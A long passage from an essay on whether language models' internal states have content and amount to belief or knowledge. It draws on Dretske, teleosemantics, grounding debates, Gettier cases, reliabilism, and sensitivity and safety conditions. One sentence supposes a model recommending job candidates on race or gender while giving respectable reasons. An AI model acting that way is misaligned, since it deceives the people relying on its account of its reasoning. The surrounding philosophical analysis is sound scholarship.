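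What a state indicates also depends on what we treat as background. In the coin-toss example, the state can indicate which city won only if we count training as part of the signal. An engineer comparing one model's responses to two prompts can reasonably hold the weights fixed, but someone checking whether the model learned the right capital can't treat its training as fixed. This is awkward for a theory of content, because what a state is about shouldn't depend on who is studying it.

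Dretske also had to explain how a state could be wrong, since on his strict definition no signal carries false information. He proposed that a state acquires its content during a learning period, when it occurs only under the right condition. It keeps that content afterwards, so it is wrong if something else triggers it. Critics, notably the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that nothing marks where the learning period ends, and that a lookalike would also have triggered the state during that period if one had been present.

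A language model has an unusually clear learning period, but that period doesn't fit Dretske's description. The training text contains falsehoods, so a state that helps to predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" develops from text that sometimes names Sydney instead. During training, the state reliably indicates at most what texts tend to say. That is often close to the truth, but Dretske's definition requires the state to match the facts without exception.

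### What the state is for

Other philosophers explain what a state represents by its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals to survive, so pumping is its function. On teleosemantic theories, which extend this idea to representation, a state represents a condition if evolution or learning kept the state because it carried information about that condition. The state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition, just as a heart can fail to pump.

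Function alone doesn't always identify what an internal state represents. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, usually a fly, a signal in its brain makes it snap. Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the signal. Snapping helped past frogs only when the thing was food, so on her account the signal means food. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system can detect, and concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its signal is wrong on Millikan's account but accurate on Neander's.

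In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea looks for the correlation that most directly explains how a system performs its task. This correlation must explain the system's success without depending on a further correlation with something else.

These accounts suggest that predicting tokens gives a model's internal states a function that concerns text. If most pages on a subject repeat a mistake, training favours weights that predict the mistake. A state that correlates with rain in Leeds helps the model predict a local news report only because rain correlates with what reporters write. On Shea's test, the state's correlation with the reports explains its usefulness more directly than its correlation with the rain does.

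Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that a language model's immediate, or "proximate", function is to predict the next token, but argue that it can also have an "ultimate" function that concerns the world. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must have a suitable causal and informational connection to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information.

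The connection between an internal state and the thing it is about can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat language models as connected to the world in the same way, through what people have written about it.

They argue only tentatively that text prediction satisfies the condition about selection. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation needs fewer parameters than one that memorises the descriptions. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation, at least in some domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose states track the board and affect its choice of moves.

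Othello is a convenient case, though, because a list of moves completely determines the board, so training can't favour a state that tracks the board over one that tracks the text, or the reverse. Ordinary writing can differ from the facts, and when it does, the model has to predict what was written. A state that tracks the facts can still help, but usually alongside others that track what a particular writer believes or wants to say.

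Coelho Mollo and Millière base their stronger argument on training after this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers by norms such as truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. If truthfulness is one of the norms, the language model acquires the function of giving true answers, and a state that leads it to a false answer misrepresents the world. The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to hold. Prey animals' alarm states represent predators even though harmless noises often trigger them.

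With human feedback, however, the causal-chain problem arises again with the raters, who reward answers they believe are true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney", so perhaps the state's function is to track what raters approve of. One reply is that raters are trying to judge the facts, and a geography lesson is still about geography even if the teacher occasionally makes a mistake. But on Shea's test, approval seems to explain the reward more directly than truth does.

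Automatic checks weaken this objection to varying degrees. When a program runs a model's code against a set of tests, the reward depends on whether the code passes, not on anyone's opinion of it. If a program instead compares the model's answers with a database, the model is rewarded for matching the database, including its errors. The clearest case would be a model that reads today's weather measurements, forecasts tomorrow's rain in Leeds, and is rewarded according to what a rain gauge then records. Its states would persist because they correlate with rain, without depending on any writer's or rater's opinion.

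It also matters whether later training selects a state. In a post about the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry useful information. But a direction for latitude that formed during text prediction might persist only because nothing disturbed it. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to answer geography questions truthfully and another only to be polite. If the direction weakened in the polite copy but stayed strong in the truthful one, that would be evidence of selection.

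Wojciech Kryszak, a reader, commented on the Brains Blog post that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked how language models differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière may not need a large difference, since they claim only that some states have content. They point out that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them.

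### Maps and colour wheels

A map of Toronto represents the city partly because its lines are arranged like the city's streets. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. If a model's vectors for cities are related to one another in the same way as the cities, the vectors as a group might represent the cities, even if no single vector resembles a city.

The standard objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928, is that such matches are too easy to produce. For example, we could assign each of 600 random vectors to a city and define one vector as "above" another whenever its city is further north. The vectors would then match the cities' north–south order perfectly, but only because we used that order to define "above".

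Shea counts only relations that the system itself uses. If later layers compare cities by their positions along some direction in the states, and those positions match latitude, the correspondence can explain the model's answers. The invented relation "above" can't explain them, because nothing in the model responds to it. Researchers therefore need to intervene on the states as well as find a good match, just as they do when testing whether a model uses a single feature.

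Even a correspondence that a model uses may fit more than one thing, as Patel and Pavlick's 2022 colour experiment with GPT-3 illustrates. GPT-3's top three answers included the right colour name about as often when Patel and Pavlick rotated all the colours together as when they kept the real pairings. In a related test, GPT-3 learned words for directions in small grids of text characters, and it also did so when they rotated the grids.

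The rotated tests suggest that GPT-3 used relations among the words, but they also show that these relations alone do little to determine which colour each name refers to. If a mapping from colour names to colours preserves similarity, and a rotation of the colour space does too, then applying the rotation after the mapping also preserves it, so the names fit the rotated colours as well as the real ones. Human colour vision is not perfectly symmetrical (pure yellow looks lighter than pure blue, for example), so a detailed map of colour similarities allows fewer alternative matches than a simple colour wheel. Even so, something other than these relations may be needed to match the word "red" with the colour red.

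Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in an early version of their paper that the examples in such a prompt can provide this. They argue that the model temporarily acquires the function of naming colours correctly, where correctness depends on the world. The rotated test makes this doubtful, because the model succeeded in it by giving answers that were wrong about the real colours. The standard for success therefore came from the examples in the prompt.

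The structure of a model's states also leaves open whether they are about the world or only about text. Patterns of word use already contain a rough map, so vectors arranged like the map are also arranged somewhat like the text. Llama-2's states gave much smaller errors on places than static word vectors did, so they match the real map better than simple word associations do, but they could still be following richer patterns in the text. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need places that most texts put in the wrong location, and a model that had some other evidence of where they really are.

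### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from the words a model writes. They imagine Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. The name he uses still refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

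Luke can therefore refer to someone he couldn't identify. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches can say something false by calling an elm a beech, because the word's meaning depends on its history and on experts who can tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model's lack of experience doesn't stop its words from referring, and that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. They think its ordinary use of language counts in favour of its belonging, but don't claim to have a decisive argument.

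Critics reply that membership requires the right intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. This is weaker than requiring speakers to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, which would mean that Luke was talking about Gödel. Luke meets Kripke's condition without thinking about it. A language model can meet it only if it has intentions, and its use of the name isn't enough to show whether it does.

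Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, its internal states may not. A printed "Peano" refers to Peano, although the printer has no state that represents him. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside the related question of whether the model itself refers to anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also finds their explanation incomplete, because it connects a model's words to earlier human uses but doesn't fully describe the model's own case.

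The two kinds of theory can be combined. Suppose a model gathers what it has learned about Peano into the vector at his name, then uses that vector to answer many questions. The community's history of using the name could determine whom it refers to, and the model's use of the vector could make the vector a record about that person. If the record included proving the incompleteness theorems among his achievements, it would be wrong about Peano, even though the description fits Gödel. Combining the theories seems the most promising way to account for content about particular people and places, but it requires evidence about the vector's role in the model as well as the history of the name.

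### The octopus and the dictionary

In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a tree on land, so its messages seem to have meaning only for the person reading them. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from text alone.

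Bender and Koller expected their octopus, which learned language only by intercepting castaways' messages, to fail when a castaway asked how to build something new, such as a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that is never detected. Plausible answers refute the prediction, but the undetected octopus's messages might still have no meaning of their own.

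Luke's example is a stronger reply because it separates learning what a word refers to from using a word that refers. Even if the octopus cannot tell a coconut from a stone, its word "coconut" could refer to coconuts if it picked up the word from the castaways in the right way. Whether its internal states concern coconuts would depend on what shaped them. If it learned only by predicting signals, the function of those states may relate only to the signals. But if one of its catapults collapsed, the castaway complained, and the octopus changed its advice until the catapults worked, the behaviour of real coconuts and rope would help to determine which internal states it kept.

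The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad agrees that most words can get their meaning from other words. He cites research suggesting that about 1,000 words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But he argues that a speaker has to connect those 1,000 directly to things, by being able to recognise and handle them. A blind person can learn about colour from descriptions because many of their words connect to the person's own experience. A language model has no such experience, so Harnad thinks its words mean something only to us.

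Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that connecting a word to a sensory image leaves the problem unsolved, because something must also make the image about an apple. They imagine a device that records everything people see, hear, feel and do, and a model that learns to predict the next moment of the recordings. This model would link "apple" with the look of apples and the movements of picking them, but like a language model, it would have access only to data that people had produced. The example is less damaging to Harnad than it looks, because he requires the ability to handle actual apples, which the imagined model also lacks.

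The remaining disagreement is about whether a system can borrow all its connections to the world. People borrow many of theirs, as with uranium, but not all. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call language models' complete dependence on others a substantial difference from the biological case. The dictionary example shows that definitions alone can't connect words to things, but not that the connection has to run through the system's own body, because training text comes from people who have handled apples. Harnad also asks what the words mean to the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether its states have content, so they could both be right. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that the connection between representations and things is the one that matters, but objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory describes this connection further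 without establishing it.

On their theory, connecting a language model to a robot doesn't automatically make the model's states about the world. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so they couldn't give its states a new function. In later systems such as RT-2, developers trained a single model to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. That training can preserve internal states because they track the position or shape of real objects.

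### Likeness by luck

In 1981, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and Putnam concluded that the trail doesn't depict him. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into an exact copy of Davidson. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise them, since it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by its words.

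Suppose a computer generates 4,096 random numbers that happen to equal a trained model's state for "Paris". At 16 bits per number, with every pattern equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. On historical theories, the vector has no content, like the ant's trail. A purely structural theory can't give a single vector content either, because a correspondence needs several. But if thousands of random vectors happened to match the trained model's vectors for thousands of cities, they would contain the same map. A theory that required only a matching structure would imply that these vectors represent the world. Shea's version would not imply this if no system used the relations among the vectors.

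The case changes if someone inserts the random vector into the trained model at the right layer. The later layers, which were trained, process it exactly as they would process the ordinary state for "Paris". If functions belong to types of state, the vector could represent Paris despite its accidental origin, much as a smoke alarm set off by a loose wire still signals smoke. But the vector has no content if a state must also come from the process that training shaped.

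Random weights could also happen to match those of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this case "Swamp LLM". The network would give the same answers as the trained model, including the right year for Karl Popper's birth. By their two conditions, its states would not be about Popper, because nothing connects them to him and no training selected them. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument wouldn't show that its words refer to him either, since the network never got his name from anyone.

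Yetman's conditions for representation, by contrast, include no requirement about history. With the weights fixed, the accidental network's states correlate with the latitudes of the cities that users name, and the network uses this correlation to answer questions, so it seems to meet all four conditions. Dretske's theory would exclude it, because he required a lawful dependence and this correlation is a coincidence.

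Historical theories oddly imply that two almost identical networks could differ in whether their states are about anything. Suppose developers trained the accidental network with rewards for true answers. Its weights might hardly change, because it would already give the same answers as the trained model, but its states could start to acquire content. Davidson accepted this kind of result and compared it to sunburn, because skin that looks exactly like sunburnt skin isn't sunburnt unless the sun burned it.

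## What would it take for such states to be knowledge?

Suppose a model's internal state represents Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the model uses that state to answer questions. On most accounts, this is knowledge only if the model believes that Canberra is the capital, the belief is true, and something other than luck connects the belief to the fact. The dispute is mainly about whether models have beliefs and what kind of connection is required.

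*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Asked whether current language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Part of the disagreement is about the word "know". About half of the computer scientists agreed that a true belief is enough for knowledge, while about half of the philosophers disagreed.

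### Four conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output. They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition more or less fully.

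To test accuracy, researchers check whether the marks are mostly right on settled facts that the model has had ample opportunity to learn, much as an interpreter of an unknown language would start with sentences about rain rather than monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but found this much harder to test. A model trained on documents that give the wrong baking temperature for cakes, for example, could have a false belief that is reasonable given those documents. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially made text.

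Coherence requires the marks to be roughly consistent. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a statement and its negation should get opposite marks. The method of reading the marks should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model would not mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

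Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the marks work across subjects. Researchers can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about plants or numbers. If the direction for truth flipped between subjects, the state would fail, even if a separate probe worked perfectly for each subject. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar flip between conversations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since marks that researchers can't find in new subjects are of little use. A model could therefore fail it and still track truth in different ways for different subjects.

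Finally, the model has to use the marks as beliefs. Suppose researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If it now recommends the newspaper, the altered state has affected its advice as a false belief would. A general test is harder to design because a belief's effect depends on what else the system is trying to do, just as a liar and an honest speaker both rely on true beliefs but say different things.

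Meeting one of the four conditions is not enough. The probes that failed on negated sentences had scored well on accuracy, and the method that relied on consistency ended up detecting negation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four, and say that if none does, calling models' states beliefs would not be very useful.

It is also an open question how strict the conditions should be. Fierro and colleagues formalise one definition of knowledge under which believing something requires believing everything that follows from it. When they asked Llama-3-8B about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. By this definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Many people would give the same answers, though, and few of us would say they don't know what a platypus is. Under a looser definition,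 which requires only true beliefs about most of the relevant consequences, the model would count as knowing that platypuses are mammals.

Beliefs should also respond to evidence, which the four conditions do not directly test. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models gave accurate and confident answers when the prompt included evidence that fitted the question, and showed low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. We would expect the first result from a believer. The second is harder to interpret, because irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged.

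### No beliefs, or beliefs from behaviour alone

Some critics think this search is misguided because language models have no beliefs to find. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it fundamentally just predicts sequences. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes a related argument about beliefs about what words mean. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks about the two places before telling them which train to take. On this view, nothing in a model's token-by-token calculation requires a thought about either place.

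Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured humans for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, but true beliefs often helped them survive. Tracking truth could likewise help a model predict text. The reply refutes the argument that prediction rules out belief, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs, so Herrmann and Levinstein want to look inside them.

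Other philosophers would say that looking inside a model is unnecessary. In decision theory, an agent's preferences can be enough to work out its beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson and David Lewis attributed beliefs by finding the interpretation that makes the best sense of what someone says and does. The best argument for this approach is that people have explained one another's behaviour by beliefs for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about brains, so requiring an internal mark of truth would hold models to a standard we have never applied to each other.

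Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal marks. They look inside the model because they think its behaviour is too limited to settle what it believes. An experimenter can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if the one they pick happens, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. This reason has weakened since 2024, because models that run code and carry out long tasks give an interpreter much more behaviour to work with. But role-play can still make that behaviour ambiguous. Gemma endorsed chakras after a scripted conversation, and its answers alone might not show whether its belief had changed or it was playing a part.

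### When a true belief is only lucky

The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that this isn't enough. In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

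A language model could be in a similar position. Suppose its training text names Anna Reed as the mayor of a town, and another woman replaces her after the cut-off. If the model infers that the town's mayor is a woman, it has good grounds, but it is right only because the voters happened to choose another woman.

It is also unclear what would justify a model's belief. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing the belief to training text that states the fact, or checking the model's stated reasoning. They count the belief about platypuses as justified because the model's step-by-step explanation was correct. But a model can write a good explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model used in job interviews might recommend a candidate because of race or gender but give respectable reasons.

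### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) explains justification by what caused a belief rather than by the reasons someone can give for it. On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because close looks are more often right.

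On this theory, known as reliabilism, people can have justified beliefs they can't defend. Goldman says that if someone learned a fact from excellent evidence but has forgotten the evidence, the belief is still justified as long as memory has preserved it. The theory suits language models, which generally can't identify the documents from which they learned about Canberra.

A belief is justified only if its whole history is sound, not just the last step. Goldman imagines a surgeon who puts a patient into a particular brain state, which automatically makes the patient believe that he is in that state. The belief is bound to be true, but it isn't justified. Researchers who implant a claim in a model are in some ways like the surgeon. Even if the claim were true, a reliabilist would ask whether implanting beliefs usually produces true ones.

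Deciding which process produced a belief is a well-known problem, which Goldman himself raised. If we define the process so narrowly that it happens only once, it is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. If we define it as "learning from training text", it covers both capital cities, which thousands of documents mention, and obscure references, which models often make up. Goldman suggests that the process should not be restricted to a particular subject. We then couldn't treat "recalling capital cities" as a separate process, so the model's mistakes about obscure references would count against its belief about Canberra. Defining the process by how often a fact appeared in training may work better, since frequency doesn't depend on the subject.

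Reliability also doesn't remove Gettier's problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest version of the theory, that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. The belief that the mayor is a woman could meet that definition without being knowledge. Goldman therefore allows that a justified true belief may fail some further requirement for knowledge.

### Sensitivity, safety and information

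In *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1981) starts from the idea that intermediate links connect a fact to a belief about it, and that those links could produce the belief even if the belief were false. For a language model, the main link is the training text.

Nozick's solution is to require that a belief be sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2009) gives the example of his belief that he is typing, which is sensitive if he wouldn't believe it when he wasn't typing. His belief that he isn't a brain in a vat is insensitive, because a brain in a vat with the same experiences would believe the same thing. Nozick also requires that the person would still hold the belief if circumstances were slightly different and it were still true. For both requirements, he compares only cases in which the person uses the same method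 to form the belief.

Whether a model's belief that Canberra is Australia's capital is sensitive depends on whether we count training as part of its method. If we hold the weights fixed, the model would output "Canberra" whichever city Australia had chosen. But if we held a person's brain fixed, nothing they remembered from school would be sensitive either, so it seems fairer to count learning as part of the method in both cases.

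*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a prompt meant to pressure a model into giving up a claim, in which the user argues that the model would have asserted the opposite just as firmly if most of its training data had done so. This is probably true, but the model's belief can still be sensitive to the fact, because the belief depends on the training data and the training data can depend on the fact. The argument has force only for claims on which the training data could easily have been wrong.

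Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, safety, in 1999. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in forming it that way. In Goldman's 1976 article "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge", a driver passes through a district full of fake barns that look real from the road, happens to look at a real one, and believes it is a barn. The driver's eyesight is good and the belief is true, but it is not safe, because a glance at almost any other building would have led to a mistake. Sensitivity and safety both depend on situations close to the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this local reliability and contrasts it with global reliability, which is the reliability of a process across many uses.

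Sosa gives an example of a belief that is safe but not sensitive. Someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. They would still have believed this if the bag had snagged on the way, so the belief is not sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so the belief is safe, and most people would call it knowledge.

A model's beliefs about the present are often insensitive, even when they are safe. Suppose Anna Reed is still the mayor. If she had resigned last month, the model would still believe she was in office, so its belief is insensitive. The belief may still be safe if no election was due and she had no reason to leave. A sailor who has had no news for a month is in the same position, and on Nozick's theory neither knows who the mayor is.

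Dretske's definition of knowledge as belief caused by information is stricter in another way, because it requires the information to rule out error. In the coin-toss example, the model's state matched the capital of X only 95% of the time, so the model would not know the capital even when it was right. Showing that a state carries some mutual information about a fact therefore falls far short of showing knowledge in Dretske's sense.

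### Four cases

The table applies these theories to four cases. In the first, the model has learned from many reliable texts that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In the second, a user looking out of a window in Leeds truthfully says that it is raining. In the third, the model says that Anna Reed is the mayor, but she left office after the cut-off. In the fourth, an untrained network happens to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". We assume for the sake of argument that each answer expresses a belief, though the untrained network would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

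| Case | Justified true belief | Reliabilism | Sensitivity | Safety | Dretske |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, from training | Yes, if the model needn't recall its sources | Yes | Yes, if training is part of the method | Yes | Yes, if we can take the texts' accuracy for granted |
| Rain, from the user | Yes, if trusting the user is justified | Depends on how broadly we define the process | Yes | Yes, unless a false report could easily have come instead | Only if the user's word rules out error |
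| The former mayor | No, because the belief is false | No | No | No | No |
| Canberra, from an untrained network | No | No | No | No, unless the method is "use these exact weights" | No |

The model doesn't know who the mayor is under any of the theories, because nobody can know something false. The theories can still differ on how good its belief is. Gettier and Goldman both accept that a justified belief can be false, so the model's belief might have been justified. If the model had said that Reed was the mayor at its training cut-off, it could have been expressing knowledge.

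The untrained network is more of a problem for the safety condition than it first seems. Its weights are fixed, so under greedy decoding it gives the same answer every time, and Canberra is unlikely to stop being the capital. The answer is therefore true in every nearby situation where the network gives it. To exclude this case, a defender of safety has to define the method more broadly, for example as "answer with whatever weights the random starting procedure produces", because almost any other draw of the weights would have given a wrong answer. The sensitivity condition excludes the network more directly, since the network would have said "Canberra" even if Sydney had been the capital.

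The theories disagree most about the rain. The user is watching the weather and would have reported a dry day if it had been dry, so the model's belief is sensitive. But suppose the model accepts whatever any user tells it, and many users joke or test it with false claims. Accepting users' claims is then an unreliable process, although accepting this user's claims is a reliable one. The model is also rather like the driver among the fake barns, because it has received an honest report but can't distinguish it from the false ones.

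### Learning from what others say

People also get most of their knowledge of distant places from what others say or write, which philosophers call testimony. Few Europeans have checked for themselves that Canberra is the capital of Australia. One tradition, going back to David Hume, holds that listeners need evidence that a speaker is trustworthy. Another, going back to Thomas Reid, holds that they may trust a speaker unless they have a reason not to.

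A model that learned about Canberra in training resembles an adult who learned it at school and has forgotten the lesson. Both preserve the belief, but they may have acquired it differently. A pupil can notice that one book is an atlas and another a novel, whereas the source of a claim made little difference to the models that Slocum and colleagues trained. If ordinary training works like this, the model depends on whoever chose the text to do much of the checking that a careful reader does. On Hume's view, the model's reliance on the text would then be poorly supported. A reliabilist could still count the result as knowledge if the chosen text was mostly right.

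*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) argues that a model's claims don't answer to the facts just because the model learned from human text. Propagandists also correct their text, but they do it to please a party or an audience, and a model trained on propaganda inherits those corrections. A model's claims answer to the facts only if people checked such claims against the things they were about and the effects of those checks survived training. People surely checked the claims about Canberra, since readers would have complained about an atlas that got them wrong.

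The user's report about the rain is closer to everyday testimony, because the speaker and listener are in the same conversation. If the user adds "sorry, that was just the sprinkler", the model can change its answer. Reynolds calls this a live route for correction and contrasts it with the constraints inherited from training, which can't respond to anything new. The correction lasts only as long as the conversation unless some other system stores it. A person who heard it, by contrast, might remember it the next day and be more careful about what that speaker says.

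Reynolds lists what a system needs to correct a new mistake. The change in the world has to reach the system and show up as a conflict. The evidence of the change must not simply repeat the original error and must be specific enough to act on, and the system must be able to change its output in time. Asking the same model again usually just repeats the error, while a reading from a weather station could meet all of these requirements. None of the theories in the table requires the ability to correct mistakes for knowledge, and a person may know the date of a battle without being able to check it. But this ability makes beliefs about changing facts much more likely to be sensitive.

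### Testing the connection

Experiments that change the training text test sensitivity only in part, because they show whether a model's states change with the text but not whether the text changes with the world. Researchers could test both links together by using facts that change naturally. For example, they could compare versions of a model trained before and after an election to see whether their states for "the mayor of the town is" differ in the right way. They would need many such offices, including some that kept the same holder, because two versions of a model differ for many other reasons.

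Rewording a question can help test whether a model's right answer is safe, meaning that the model could not easily have been wrong. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 whether it was easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the right answer, a ball on a box, in all ten attempts. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said in eight of ten attempts that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. If the same process produced both answers, the model could easily have been wrong about the ball too. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the test than as evidence about current models.

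Yildirim and Paul use the example to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to perform a wide range of tasks well, which they accept that language models have. Worldly knowledge requires a model of how things are and behave, such as how objects balance. A system could translate between two languages, for instance, by learning how their phrases correspond, with little grasp of what they describe. Yildirim and Paul expect language models to have only some worldly knowledge, because detailed models of the world take a lot of computation and rough ones are good enough for most tasks. Instrumental knowledge avoids much of the dispute about belief, but knowing how to do something doesn't settle whether the model knows that Canberra is Australia's capital.

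Misleading conversations also test whether a model's belief is safe, though the result depends on which conversations count as close to the actual one. A model that abandons a fact after an elaborate role-play may still know it in ordinary use, just as an actor who denies a fact on stage still knows it. If a mild objection from a user changes both the model's answer and its internal state, the belief was probably never safe. Researchers therefore have to measure both, because a model might change its answer while its internal state still marks the original claim as true.
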